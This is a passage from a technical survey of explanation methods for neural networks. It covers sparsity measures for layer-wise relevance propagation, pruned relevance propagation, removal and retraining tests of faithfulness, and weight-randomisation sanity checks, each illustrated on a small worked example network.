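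The participation number has the opposite weakness for comparing layers. Fernández and colleagues point out that it is the same for two equal scores out of two as for two out of sixteen. They propose dividing the logarithm of the effective number by ln(N) and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

Layer width also matters when a method ranks all the units of a network together. Khakzar and colleagues rank units this way, and argue that the scores are comparable because each layer's scores add up to a change in the same output. But if every layer has the same total, units in narrower layers have larger scores on average, so a single cut-off for the whole network tends to favour them. In the example, the average is 3.5 in the second hidden layer and 2.33 in the first, which is wider.

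In convolutional networks, the result also depends on whether one counts channels or the individual positions within them, which many papers call neurons. Suppose one channel has relevance 5 at one position and −5 at another, while a second channel has 1 at each of two positions. If one takes the absolute value at each position, the first channel has 83% of the total. If one sums each channel's scores first, the first channel's scores cancel and the second channel has 100%.

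Sparsity can also change with depth. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that the contributions of hidden units in image classifiers became sparser from layer to layer. In the example, they become less sparse, with participation numbers of 1.13 out of 3 units in the first hidden layer and 1.69 out of 2 in the second. Anyone reporting a sparsity figure for a network therefore needs to state which layers it covers.

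The formulas also work for ablation effects. The drops in the example's logit under zero ablation, 6.5, −0.5 and 0, have a participation number of 1.15, close to the 1.13 for relevance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) made a similar comparison, averaging over test inputs. Changing the learning rule raised participation from 0.34 to 0.81 when computed from activations and outgoing weights, and from 0.42 to 0.80 when computed from ablation effects. Similar values mean that the two sets of scores are about equally concentrated, but they could still be concentrated on different units.

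### Conflicting uses of the word "sparsity"

Sparsity, when given as a percentage, usually means the share of units a method removed. When Khakzar and colleagues report a sparsity of 90%, their method kept the top 10% of units. They also cite a sparsity of about 87% for an earlier method that learns a gate for each unit, meaning it kept about 13%.

Other papers use "sparsity" for how much an explanation keeps. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a decision as having "low decision sparsity" when only a few features are needed to explain it. When sparsity refers to how much is removed, low sparsity means that the explanation keeps nearly everything.

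The kept share avoids this ambiguity. If sparsity means the fraction removed, it equals 100% minus the kept share. Keeping only a1 in the example's first layer gives a kept share of 33%, or a sparsity of 67% in this sense. The share of relevance retained, here 94%, cannot be computed from the kept share.

### Silent units, rules and cut-offs

An explanation may be sparse because of the network's activity, the propagation rule or a cut-off applied to the scores. A single sparsity figure is not enough to tell these causes apart.

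Silent units get no relevance under any of the four LRP rules. If half of a layer is silent and the other half shares the relevance equally, the Gini index is 0.5, even though relevance is not concentrated among the active units. Recomputing the measure for the active units alone shows how much of the sparsity comes from silent units. In the example, leaving out a3 lowers the Gini index from 0.625 to 0.44, out of a maximum of 0.5 for two units.

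The terminology is again inconsistent. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses "silent" for a unit that is active but has little effect on the output, sometimes because its effects along different paths cancel. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that further training can activate a unit that was inactive for a whole batch of inputs, so such a unit may not be permanently "dead".

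The next table uses the scores from the previous section to compare propagation rules on the same network, input and layer.

| Rule | Shares of a1 and a2 | Gini index | Participation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 94%, 6% | 0.625 | 1.13 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 93%, 7% | 0.623 | 1.14 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 99%, 1% | 0.662 | 1.01 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 93%, 7% | 0.619 | 1.15 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 72%, 28% | 0.479 | 1.68 |

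The gamma rule looks sparsest because its positive and negative scores for a2 nearly cancel. At γ = 5/6 they cancel exactly, and the explanation is as sparse as possible even though a2 still affects both b1 and b2. α = 2 gives the least sparse result here but made GoogLeNet's heatmaps too sparse, so a rule's effect on sparsity varies between networks and layers.

Users can make any explanation as sparse as they like by applying a cut-off. Removing a2 from the list, for example, lowers the participation number to 1, but only because of the choice to remove it. A sparsity figure computed after a cut-off is informative only when reported with the share of relevance lost or a test of the remaining units.

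### Pruned relevance propagation

Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, apply a cut-off during the backward pass instead of at the end. The network itself stays intact, and the method can prune different units for different inputs. At each hidden layer, it works as follows:

1. It computes the relevance of every unit in the layer with an ordinary LRP step.
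2. It separates positive from negative relevance and sorts each group by size.
3. In each group, it sets the smallest scores to zero, as long as together they hold no more than a chosen proportion p of the group's relevance.
4. It gives the removed relevance to the remaining units, then continues to the next layer.

The method does not prune the input layer, because nothing is propagated further from there and pruning would amount to hiding the weakest pixels.

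The two variants differ in the fourth step. PLRP-λ multiplies all remaining scores by the same factor to restore the earlier total. PLRP-M sets the activations of the removed units to zero in the LRP formula and repeats the step, so the formula redistributes the relevance. This can flip the sign of a unit's score, which PLRP-λ never does.

p is a proportion of relevance, not of units. Instead of fixing p in advance, the user can prune until the ratio of sparsity gained to relevance removed falls below a chosen minimum.

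In the example, b1 and b2 have relevance scores of 5 and 2. With p = 0.3, the method may remove up to 2.1 of this relevance, so it removes b2 and gives b1 the full 7. Both variants do this. Under the basic rule, a1 then gets 8.4 and a2 gets −1.4. Each is the only unit with its sign, so the method prunes neither. The first layer's participation number rises from 1.13 to 1.32, so pruning one layer made the layer below it less sparse. The scores of the inputs x1 and x2 change from 4 and 3 to 2.8 and 4.2, so x2 now appears more important than x1, even though the removed unit had less than a third of the relevance.

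Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with values of p from 0 to 0.95. They used ECSSD, a data set with exact outlines of the main objects, and 3,900 ImageNet images. The Gini index of the heatmaps rose sharply as p increased, and much of the gain came at p below 0.2. More of the relevance also fell inside the objects, until high values of p began to remove relevance there too. PLRP-λ produced sparser heatmaps than PLRP-M at the same p.

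Faithfulness became slightly worse in most settings. To test it, the researchers altered parts of the image in order of relevance and measured how quickly the class score fell. The score fell more slowly than with ordinary LRP, except for PLRP-M at p below 0.3. At p = 0.15, the initial drop was about as steep as with ordinary LRP, and the difference came from features further down the ranking. Moderate pruning therefore seems to keep the most important features. The researchers advise caution with small differences on this test, since the result can depend on how the image is altered.

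They also applied the method to networks trained on synthetic DNA sequences of 250 bases, whose relevant patterns were known. Both variants gave sparser scores and placed more relevance on those patterns. In one sequence, PLRP-λ kept weak scores inside the patterns while removing stronger noise elsewhere, which a simple cut-off on the final scores could not have done. They did not test faithfulness on these sequences, because small changes are not well defined for discrete bases.

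These results concern input features. The method also makes the scores in hidden layers sparser, but the experiments did not ablate the hidden units it kept. The small example shows that removing weak units, as the method does, can do harm.

### Changing the network instead of the explanation

Much of the related work since then prunes the network itself. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) mentions pruning relevance maps as a separate line of research, but uses explanation scores to decide which layers to prune.

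It is unclear whether pruning a network makes its explanations sparser. *Smaller is Better* (2025) found that most pruning strategies hardly changed the Gini index of explanations for vehicle vision systems, even though the heatmaps looked clearer. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) found that moderate pruning of a ResNet-18 made heatmaps both sparser and more faithful. The two studies used different networks and data, so their results may not conflict.

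The training method also affects sparsity. Chalasani and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which slightly alters each training input to increase the network's error. They proved that in one-layer networks, adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of weakly predictive features. In experiments with deeper networks on two simple image data sets, it made the feature scores much sparser with little loss of accuracy. A standard penalty on large weights had a much smaller effect in these networks. Because adversarial training produces a different network, the sparser scores are weak evidence about how the original network makes decisions.

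### Counting the features a decision needs

The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) of Sun, Chen and colleagues counts how many features it takes to change the decision, whereas the measures so far describe the scores. Its two versions both compare the input with a reference, such as the average member of the other class. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the reference's features that must be changed to the input's values to produce the input's class. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the input's features that must be changed to the reference's values to lose that class.

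In their loan example, a model rates an applicant as high risk. The applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The reference has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. Giving the reference the larger loan is enough to make it high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Making the applicant low risk requires changing the loan and one other feature, so SEV⁻ is 2.

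SEV was designed for tabular data with meaningful features, but the same count works for the hidden units of the example network. With zero activation as the reference, setting a1 to zero lowers the logit to 0.5. If the network chooses the class when the logit exceeds 4, this changes the decision, so SEV⁻ is 1. If the threshold were 0.2, the network would still choose the class without a1, and SEV⁻ would be 2. The relevance scores and all four concentration measures are the same in both cases, because they do not depend on the threshold.

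An intermediate approach ranks features using the explanation, then uses the model to determine how many of them to count. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes one such measure, effective complexity, as the smallest number of important features that must be kept to hold the model's expected loss within a given tolerance. *DocXEval* (2026) applies a version of it to models that process documents, alongside entropy and the fraction of features above a threshold.

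Unlike the concentration measures, SEV depends on the model's output, but it also depends heavily on the reference. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives a credit application whose SEV⁻ is 3, 2, 3 or 1 under four ways of choosing the reference. A distant reference tends to give a lower count, but it can also produce an impossible case, such as a 21-year-old with 15 years of credit history. The model's response to such an input may reveal little about its decisions on real applicants.

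## Testing faithfulness on a single input

The Sparse Explanation Value counts how many features must change for the decision to change. Removal tests also change features and observe the output, but they follow the order an explanation gives, so their results depend on the explanation as well as the network.

### Removal curves

A removal test for one image works as follows:

1. Divide the image into features, such as pixels or square patches, and rank them by relevance.
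2. Replace the top feature with something uninformative, such as zero, an average colour, random noise or a blurred copy.
3. Run the network again and record the score of the class it originally predicted.
4. Go on to the next feature without restoring the earlier ones, until L features are gone.

The recorded scores form a curve, which falls steeply if the network relied on the features at the top of the ranking. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, summarised the curve by the area over it, the AOPC:

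AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

Here f is the class score, x₀ is the original input and xₖ is the input after k removals. For one input, the AOPC is the average drop in score along the curve. Samek and colleagues then averaged this value over all images in a data set.

In the example network, the basic rule gives x1 a relevance of 4 and x2 a relevance of 3. Setting x1 to zero lowers the logit from 7 to 3, and setting x2 to zero as well lowers it to 0. The drops from the original logit are 0, 4 and 7, so the AOPC is 3.67. Pruned relevance propagation gives x1 a relevance of 2.8 and x2 a relevance of 4.2, so x2 is removed first. The drops are then 0, 3 and 7, and the AOPC is 3.33.

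The test can also be run by removing the least relevant features first, in which case a good ranking keeps the score high for as long as possible. This order tests whether the top-ranked features are enough to support the output, whereas removing the most relevant features first tests whether the output depends on them. The results can differ if, for example, the network can recognise a dog from either of two patches alone. Removing one patch then hardly changes the score, even though that patch would be enough to sustain it.

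Some papers use an insertion test, which starts from an empty input and restores the most relevant features first. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, points out that this duplicates the test that removes the least relevant features first, because removing the bottom 90% of the features produces the same input as restoring the top 10%.

Many recent papers run both orders and report the area between the two curves. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, a German AI research centre, also lists the average change and the areas over and under a single curve. Papers may call any of these measures "faithfulness", so their numbers are often not comparable.

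### Removing hidden units

The same test works for a hidden layer if we treat its activations as the features. In the first hidden layer of the example, the basic rule ranks the units a1, a3, a2, because a2 has negative relevance. The positive-only rule ranks them a1, a2, a3. The table shows what happens when we set the units to zero in each order.

| | Basic rule | Positive-only rule |
|---|---|---|
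| Most relevant first | a1, a3, a2 | a1, a2, a3 |
| Logit at each step | 7, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 7, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| AOPC (higher is better) | 5 | 5.125 |
| Least relevant first | a2, a3, a1 | a3, a2, a1 |
| Logit at each step | 7, 7.5, 7.5, 0 | 7, 7, 7.5, 0 |
| Average logit (higher is better) | 5.5 | 5.375 |
| Area between the curves | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The positive-only rule does better when the most relevant units are removed first, and the basic rule does better when the least relevant are removed first. The area between the curves is the same for both rules.

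The results conflict because the effect of a2 depends on whether a1 is still active. On the original input, a2 lowers the logit through b1 by more than it raises it through b2. Once a1 is removed, b1 is inactive regardless of a2, so a2 can only raise the logit. The most-relevant-first test always removes a1 before a2, so it measures a2's effect in a network that no longer behaves as it did on the original input.

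Removal curves also don't depend on the size of the scores, only on their order. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 gives a1 and a2 scores of 11.5 and −4.5, while the basic rule gives 7.5 and −0.5, but the order is the same, so the curves are too. Some tests don't use the sign either. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which evaluates explanations of an image model called VMamba, ranks pixels by the absolute value of their relevance. In the example, this would put a2 second under both rules, so both would get the same test result.

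### Why relevance and ablation effects differ

We can check a unit's score by ablating only that unit. In the earlier comparison of rules, setting a2 to zero raised the logit from 7 to 7.5, which agrees with the basic rule and contradicts the positive-only rule. Setting a1 to zero lowers the logit by 6.5, less than the basic rule's score of 7.5, because a1 contributed 6 to b1 but b1 can fall only from 5 to 0.

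Both numbers are correct. The relevance of 7.5 is a1's share of the original computation, in which a2 lowered b1 by 1. The drop of 6.5 is the difference between that computation and another in which b1 is inactive, so a2 cannot lower it. Relevance shares must add up to the logit, at least without biases, but ablation effects don't have to.

In this example, each rule's scores also match the ablation effects exactly if we remove the units one after the other in a particular order. Removing a2 first raises the logit by 0.5, and then removing a1 lowers it by 7.5, which matches the basic rule's scores of −0.5 for a2 and 7.5 for a1. Removing a1 first lowers the logit by 6.5, and then removing a2 lowers it by another 0.5, which matches the positive-only scores. Scores in larger networks will not generally match ablation effects exactly, but the example shows that the effect of removing a2 depends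 on whether a1 has already been removed. Averaging over both orders gives 7 for a1 and 0 for a2. These averages are the units' Shapley values, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors.

This difference can affect which reasons a rejected credit applicant is given. Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a rejection letter with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one.

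Changing one factor at a time can fail too, as in the earlier saturation example, where setting either input to zero left the output unchanged.

### Inputs and activations the network never saw

The main objection to removal tests is that they create inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network may fail on a photograph covered with grey squares because the squares remove information or because they make the image look strange.

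Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. Their ResNet-50 classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of ImageNet images. When they replaced a random 90% of each image with average values, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained enough information to classify most of them, so most of the original fall came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images.

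Comparing each curve with the curve for a random ranking helps but does not solve the problem, because two rankings may remove equally important pixels and still produce images that differ in how closely they resemble the network's training data.

Ablation can create impossible activations in the same way. Suppose the inputs of the example network cannot be negative, as is usual for pixel brightness. Then a1 is zero only if both inputs are zero, in which case a2 is zero too. Setting a1 to zero while a2 stays at 1 therefore creates a state that no input could produce. Setting a2 to zero does not have this problem, because the input x1 = x2 = 1.5 gives the activations 3, 0 and 0, and a logit of 7.5. The result for a2 is therefore better supported than the drop of 6.5 for a1. Checking whether some real input would produce a given set of activations is much harder in a large network.

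Researchers have tried several replacements to reduce the problem:

- Samek and colleagues used random pixel values, on the grounds that a region is relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.
- *MambaLIFT* uses the average colour as its main replacement, chosen in advance, and repeats the test with blurring because the results depend on this choice.
- *READ* either fills the removed parts of a video with the clip's average or leaves them out, so that the model processes a shorter sequence.
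- Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, drew new values for the removed features from an estimate of what is likely given the remaining ones.

Replacing a removed feature with a likely value keeps the altered input more realistic. But if the remaining features largely determine the removed one, the new value will be close to the old one, and the output will hardly change even if the network relies heavily on that feature. For hidden units, activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on another input, a method also used with language models.

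### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more radical solution, remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They computed explanations for every image in the training and test sets, replaced the top-ranked pixels with average values, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The new network is therefore tested on the same kind of images it was trained on. If its accuracy is low, the removed pixels must have held information that the network could not get from the remaining ones.

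They tested 18 methods on three large image data sets and trained five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation (which passes back only positive gradients) and integrated gradients (which add up gradients between a blank image and the real one) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the explanations of many noisy copies of an image, did much better. They did not test LRP.

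*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps only the top-ranked features and checks whether a new network can still learn from them. It considers retraining one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because retraining deals directly with unfamiliar inputs, but notes that it takes a lot of compute, since every point on the curve requires training a network.

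A more serious drawback is that the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have held the same information.

This second possibility can hide what the original classifier relied on. The Fisher vector classifier described earlier recognised many horse pictures by a source tag in the corner. If we removed the tag from all pictures and trained a new classifier, it could learn to recognise the horses themselves and do just as well. The retraining test would then wrongly suggest that the tag was unimportant to the original classifier.

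Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a similar difficulty. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 at the top. As they removed these 12 features, accuracy fell quickly without retraining. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone, which they took as evidence that retraining gives the right answer.

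But in their formula for the data, all 16 features share a common source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The 12 features were therefore useful to the original model, and the quick fall in accuracy at least partly reflected how that model worked. Retraining measures where the data contain information about the label, whereas an explanation of a decision is supposed to show which features this particular network used.

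Retraining is even less suitable for hidden units. If we removed a unit and trained the network again, other units could learn to compute the same feature.

Retraining scores can also improve when the explanation does not. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with an example in which the data are two random bits and the label is the first bit. Suppose an explanation points to the first bit for one model and to the second for another. An explanation that always points to the first bit contains no information about which model it is explaining, but it scores better because removing the first bit removes all information about the label.

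Song and colleagues found the same effect with real images. They blurred heatmaps without using the image or the network, so the blurring could not add information about the network's decision. It still improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant of the test meant to reduce such distortions.

The shape of the removed area seems to be the reason. Networks retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed were right 71.0% of the time. When the missing half was a single random rectangle, accuracy was only 28.2%, because a rectangle can cover a whole bird, while scattered gaps are easy to fill in. Both sets of pixels were chosen without using the network. A propagation rule that produces smoother heatmaps could therefore do well on this test without being more faithful.

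### Comparisons of LRP with other methods

Samek and colleagues ran the first large removal test. They replaced up to 100 small squares, or 15.7% of the image, in 5,040 images from each of three data sets. LRP did best, with the highest AOPC on all three, and the epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. Heatmaps based on the size of the gradient did worst, and on one data set they did worse than a random ranking. This was a fairly easy comparison for LRP because those heatmaps measure sensitivity, not contribution.

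Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) later used networks that recognise from brain scans what a person is doing or feeling. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, they set the most relevant points of each scan to zero and noted how many they had to remove before accuracy fell to chance. LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients needed fewer removals than plain gradients and several related methods. Gradient times input did about as well as LRP.

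The same study found nearly the opposite order for plausibility. Heatmaps from the gradient-based methods agreed better with a standard statistical analysis of the brain activity. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend LRP and similar methods for understanding the network, and gradient-based methods for understanding the brain. Their test of whether explanations depend on the trained weights produced yet another ranking.

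Removing points by setting them to zero probably helped LRP in this study. LRP and gradient times input give no relevance to a point whose value is already zero. The plain gradient can be large at such a point, so it can rank the point highly even though removing it changes nothing.

Bley and colleagues provide some of the strongest recent evidence for LRP, but they tested it on support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are older than ordinary neural networks and work differently. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns an input to the majority class among the most similar training examples. They rewrote each classifier as a network that makes the same decisions, then applied LRP rules designed for that network. Among six methods for support vector machines, LRP was best or second-best on 8 of 11 data sets. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, it beat both alternatives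 on 9 of 11 data sets. One alternative removed single features, and the other estimated Shapley values from a small number of removal sequences.

LRP sometimes won by a large margin. On a set of chest X-rays, the removal curve averaged 0.19 for LRP and 0.85 for the better alternative (lower is better). For nearest-neighbour classifiers, removing one feature rarely changes the majority among the neighbours, so tests of single features detect very little. For support vector machines, rewriting the classifier as a network improved even gradient times input, so some of LRP's advantage came from the rewriting, but the LRP rules improved the results further.

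Results for image networks are less favourable. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) tested the basic rule on VGG-16 by blurring patches of 200 photographs in both orders. The area between the curves was barely larger than for a random heatmap. Positive and negative relevance alternated from pixel to pixel and largely cancelled within each patch, and the rule assigned 92% of the output to the biases. The basic rule gets the sign of a2 right in the example network, but that network is shallow and has no biases.

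Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate them through attention, which the usual LRP rules were not designed for. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared four methods on such a model by setting each image's 196 patches to zero one at a time. The table shows the results for ImageNet.

| Method | Area under curve, least relevant first | Area under curve, most relevant first | Difference |
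|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| LRP | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

LRP did better than attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, but worse than two other methods for vision transformers, BiCAM and AGCAM. BiCAM, which the paper introduces, had the largest difference. AGCAM did slightly better when the most relevant patches were removed first, so which of the two does better depends on the removal order.

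*HiLRP* (2026) makes a broader comparison, covering 14 methods and 10 architectures, and finds that no earlier method is reliable on every family of vision transformers. One of its tests, faithfulness correlation, checks whether the summed scores of random groups of features correlate with the drop in output when those groups are removed. The results were indistinguishable from noise for every combination of model and method where the test could be computed, so ranking the methods by this test would have been meaningless.

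A high score can also mean that a method resembles the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that optimises its rankings directly for removal and insertion curves, and it scored higher than the standard methods. On convolutional networks, methods that cover parts of the image also compared well with gradient-based ones, as expected, since they measure much the same thing as the test. Such methods are a good choice for someone who wants to know how the network responds to covered images, but their scores do not establish that they describe its internal computation better.

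### Why faithfulness tests disagree

In their analysis of November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues divide a faithfulness test into three choices:

- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs the test sets beside the original;
- the assessment, meaning what counts as a good response to each altered input;
- the aggregation, meaning how the test combines the assessments into one number.

They describe eight existing tests in these terms. For example, the AOPC and comprehensiveness both average the drop in score after features are removed. The two tests differ only in their comparisons, because comprehensiveness removes one fixed set of features at once while the AOPC removes a growing set. Hidden-unit ablation fits the scheme if we treat the upper layers as the model and the activations as its input, but remove-and-retrain does not fit because it changes the model.

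To show that the choices matter, Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations using three tests. Infidelity is the squared error of the relevance scores as predictions of these drops. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the top two features, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those two.

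| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one test. The explanation in the top row predicts each drop in the score exactly, but features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. Feature 1 affects the score a great deal when the other features are present and very little when they are absent. The model is not especially unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

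The example network produces similar conflicts. The basic rule's top two units are a1 and a3, while the positive-only rule's are a1 and a2.

- Removing the top two lowers the logit by 6.5 for the basic rule and 7 for the positive-only rule, so comprehensiveness favours the positive-only rule.
- Keeping only the top two gives a logit of 7.5 for the basic rule and 7 for the positive-only rule. Sufficiency favours the basic rule, because a higher logit counts as better. If the aim were to reproduce the original logit of 7, the positive-only rule would win.
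- Infidelity, with one unit set to zero at a time, gives a tie. The basic rule is off by 1 for a1, and the positive-only rule is off by 1 for a2. The gamma rule with γ = 1 beats both, although it gives a2 the wrong sign.

The altered activations are the same in the second case, and only the definition of a good result has changed, which shows how much the assessment matters. The case also shows that a high sufficiency score can come from leaving out evidence against the decision, here a2, and including a silent unit instead.

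Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these disagreements arise mostly because each test checks a different claim, not because of measurement errors. A list of relevance scores could mean that the output depends on the top features, that those features are enough to produce it, or that each score predicts the effect of removing its feature. They argue that the intended use of the explanation should determine which claim to test. In the credit example, a letter meant to help the applicant improve has to identify changes that would affect the outcome.

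This seems unavoidable, since some of the three claims can hold without the others even in a network with five hidden units. But it does not make all tests equally good. The noise that *HiLRP* found in faithfulness correlation and the effect of blurring on retraining scores are defects whatever the tests are used for.

A claim that one method is "more faithful" than another is therefore incomplete without the removal order, the replacement value, the output measured and how the results were combined. It also needs the propagation rule, since "LRP" covers rules that give a2 different signs. The claim is more convincing if the result holds for several replacement values and both removal orders, and if the difference between the methods is large compared with the variation across those settings.

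The test should also match the intended conclusion. To find out whether a2 counted against the decision, we should ablate a2 alone, preferably with a replacement that a real input could produce. To find out whether a1 and b1 are enough to explain the decision, we should keep them, remove the rest, and check that the remaining units behave as they did before. A good AOPC does not answer either question. Most published comparisons also report averages over hundreds or thousands of inputs, and a method that does better on average may still give a worse explanation of the decision a user is asking about.

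## Whether the explanation depends on the trained weights

An explanation can do well on a removal test without depending much on what the network has learned. In many test photographs the object stands out from its background, so even an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network or training data, would mark pixels the classifier needs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several explanation methods with an edge detector and found that some of the explanations looked strikingly similar to its output.

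### The randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and checking whether the explanation changes. The main version of their test randomises the layers one after another, from output to input, and recomputes the explanation at each step. Randomising the output layer alone makes the predictions meaningless, so the explanation should change at the first step.

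Several similarity scores, including SSIM and rank correlation, measured how much each explanation changed as blocks of layers were randomized. SSIM compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. Rank correlation equals 1 if two explanations rank the pixels in the same order and is near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The plain gradient changed substantially, but guided backpropagation gave almost the same map throughout. With gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks were randomized, yet the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. The basic LRP rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, so it should pass this test if the signs are kept.

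In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) ran the test on other relevance rules, using 200 images and two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The positive-only rule failed, and so did the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) and deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the positive-only rule in hidden layers. Their maps kept an SSIM close to 1 even when some convolutional layers were random. Of the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed.

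In a second test, Sixt and colleagues left the network intact and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The failing methods again produced almost identical maps, while the others had SSIM values between 0.4 and 0.8. This result is more damaging than the first because the network was unaltered. For VGG-16, the positive-only map explaining "Persian cat" is practically the same as the one explaining "King Charles spaniel".

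### Why positive-only rules lose the class

One backward step of LRP can be written as a matrix with a column for each upper unit, listing the shares of relevance that this unit passes to the units below. Under the positive-only rule, no share is negative and each column adds up to 1. For the example network, multiplying the matrix for the step from the first hidden layer to the inputs by the matrix for the step above it gives:

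```
| 2/3  1  0 |   | 1  3/4 |   | 0.67  0.75 |
| 1/3  0  1 | × | 0  1/4 | = | 0.33  0.25 |
                | 0   0  |
```

The columns of the result show how relevance from b1 and b2 reaches x1 and x2. Suppose the network has two classes, A and B, with logits b1 and b2 respectively. The next table gives each unit's share of the explained logit in percent and the cosine similarity of the two explanations. The similarity is 1 if their scores are proportional and 0 if they have no units in common, as at the top.

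| Layer | Positive-only, A | Positive-only, B | Cosine | Basic, A | Basic, B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1, b2 | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 0 | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 0 |
| a1, a2, a3 | 100, 0, 0 | 75, 25, 0 | 0.95 | 120, −20, 0 | 75, 25, 0 | 0.88 |
| x1, x2 | 67, 33 | 75, 25 | 0.99 | 40, 60 | 100, 0 | 0.55 |

Under the positive-only rule, the explanations for the two classes become more alike with each step, because both classes pass relevance to the same lower units and there are no negative shares to make the explanations differ again. The basic rule counts a2 against class A and for class B, so the explanations differ again at the inputs.

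If we keep the same matrix and randomise the output weights, the positive-only rule gives x1 between 67% and 75% of the relevance for any positive logit computed from b1 and b2. Under the basic rule, x1's share can take any value.

Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose each layer has two units and the columns of its matrix are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The shares for the two classes differ by 30 percentage points after one step, 9 after two, 2.7 after three and 0.24 after five. Both columns of the product approach (0.57, 0.43) as layers are added. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one column has rank one, and it turns any relevance from above into the same pattern, apart from size and sign. Heatmaps are usually rescaled before display, which removes the differences in size.

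Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one, provided the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The theorem does not establish whether 16 layers are enough to get close to rank one. In simulations with random positive matrices of the same sizes as VGG-16's layers, the columns of the product became identical to within rounding error after about seven steps.

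They then checked trained networks by replacing the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, passing it down, and comparing the results of two such runs. The cosine similarity between the two runs reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the methods that failed the randomisation test. The median similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999, even in a six-layer network.

Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, since its backward pass is not a product of non-negative matrices. Nie and Zhang (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, attribute its behaviour to the extra ReLU it applies to the gradient and to the local connections of convolutional networks.

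### The layers and rules most affected

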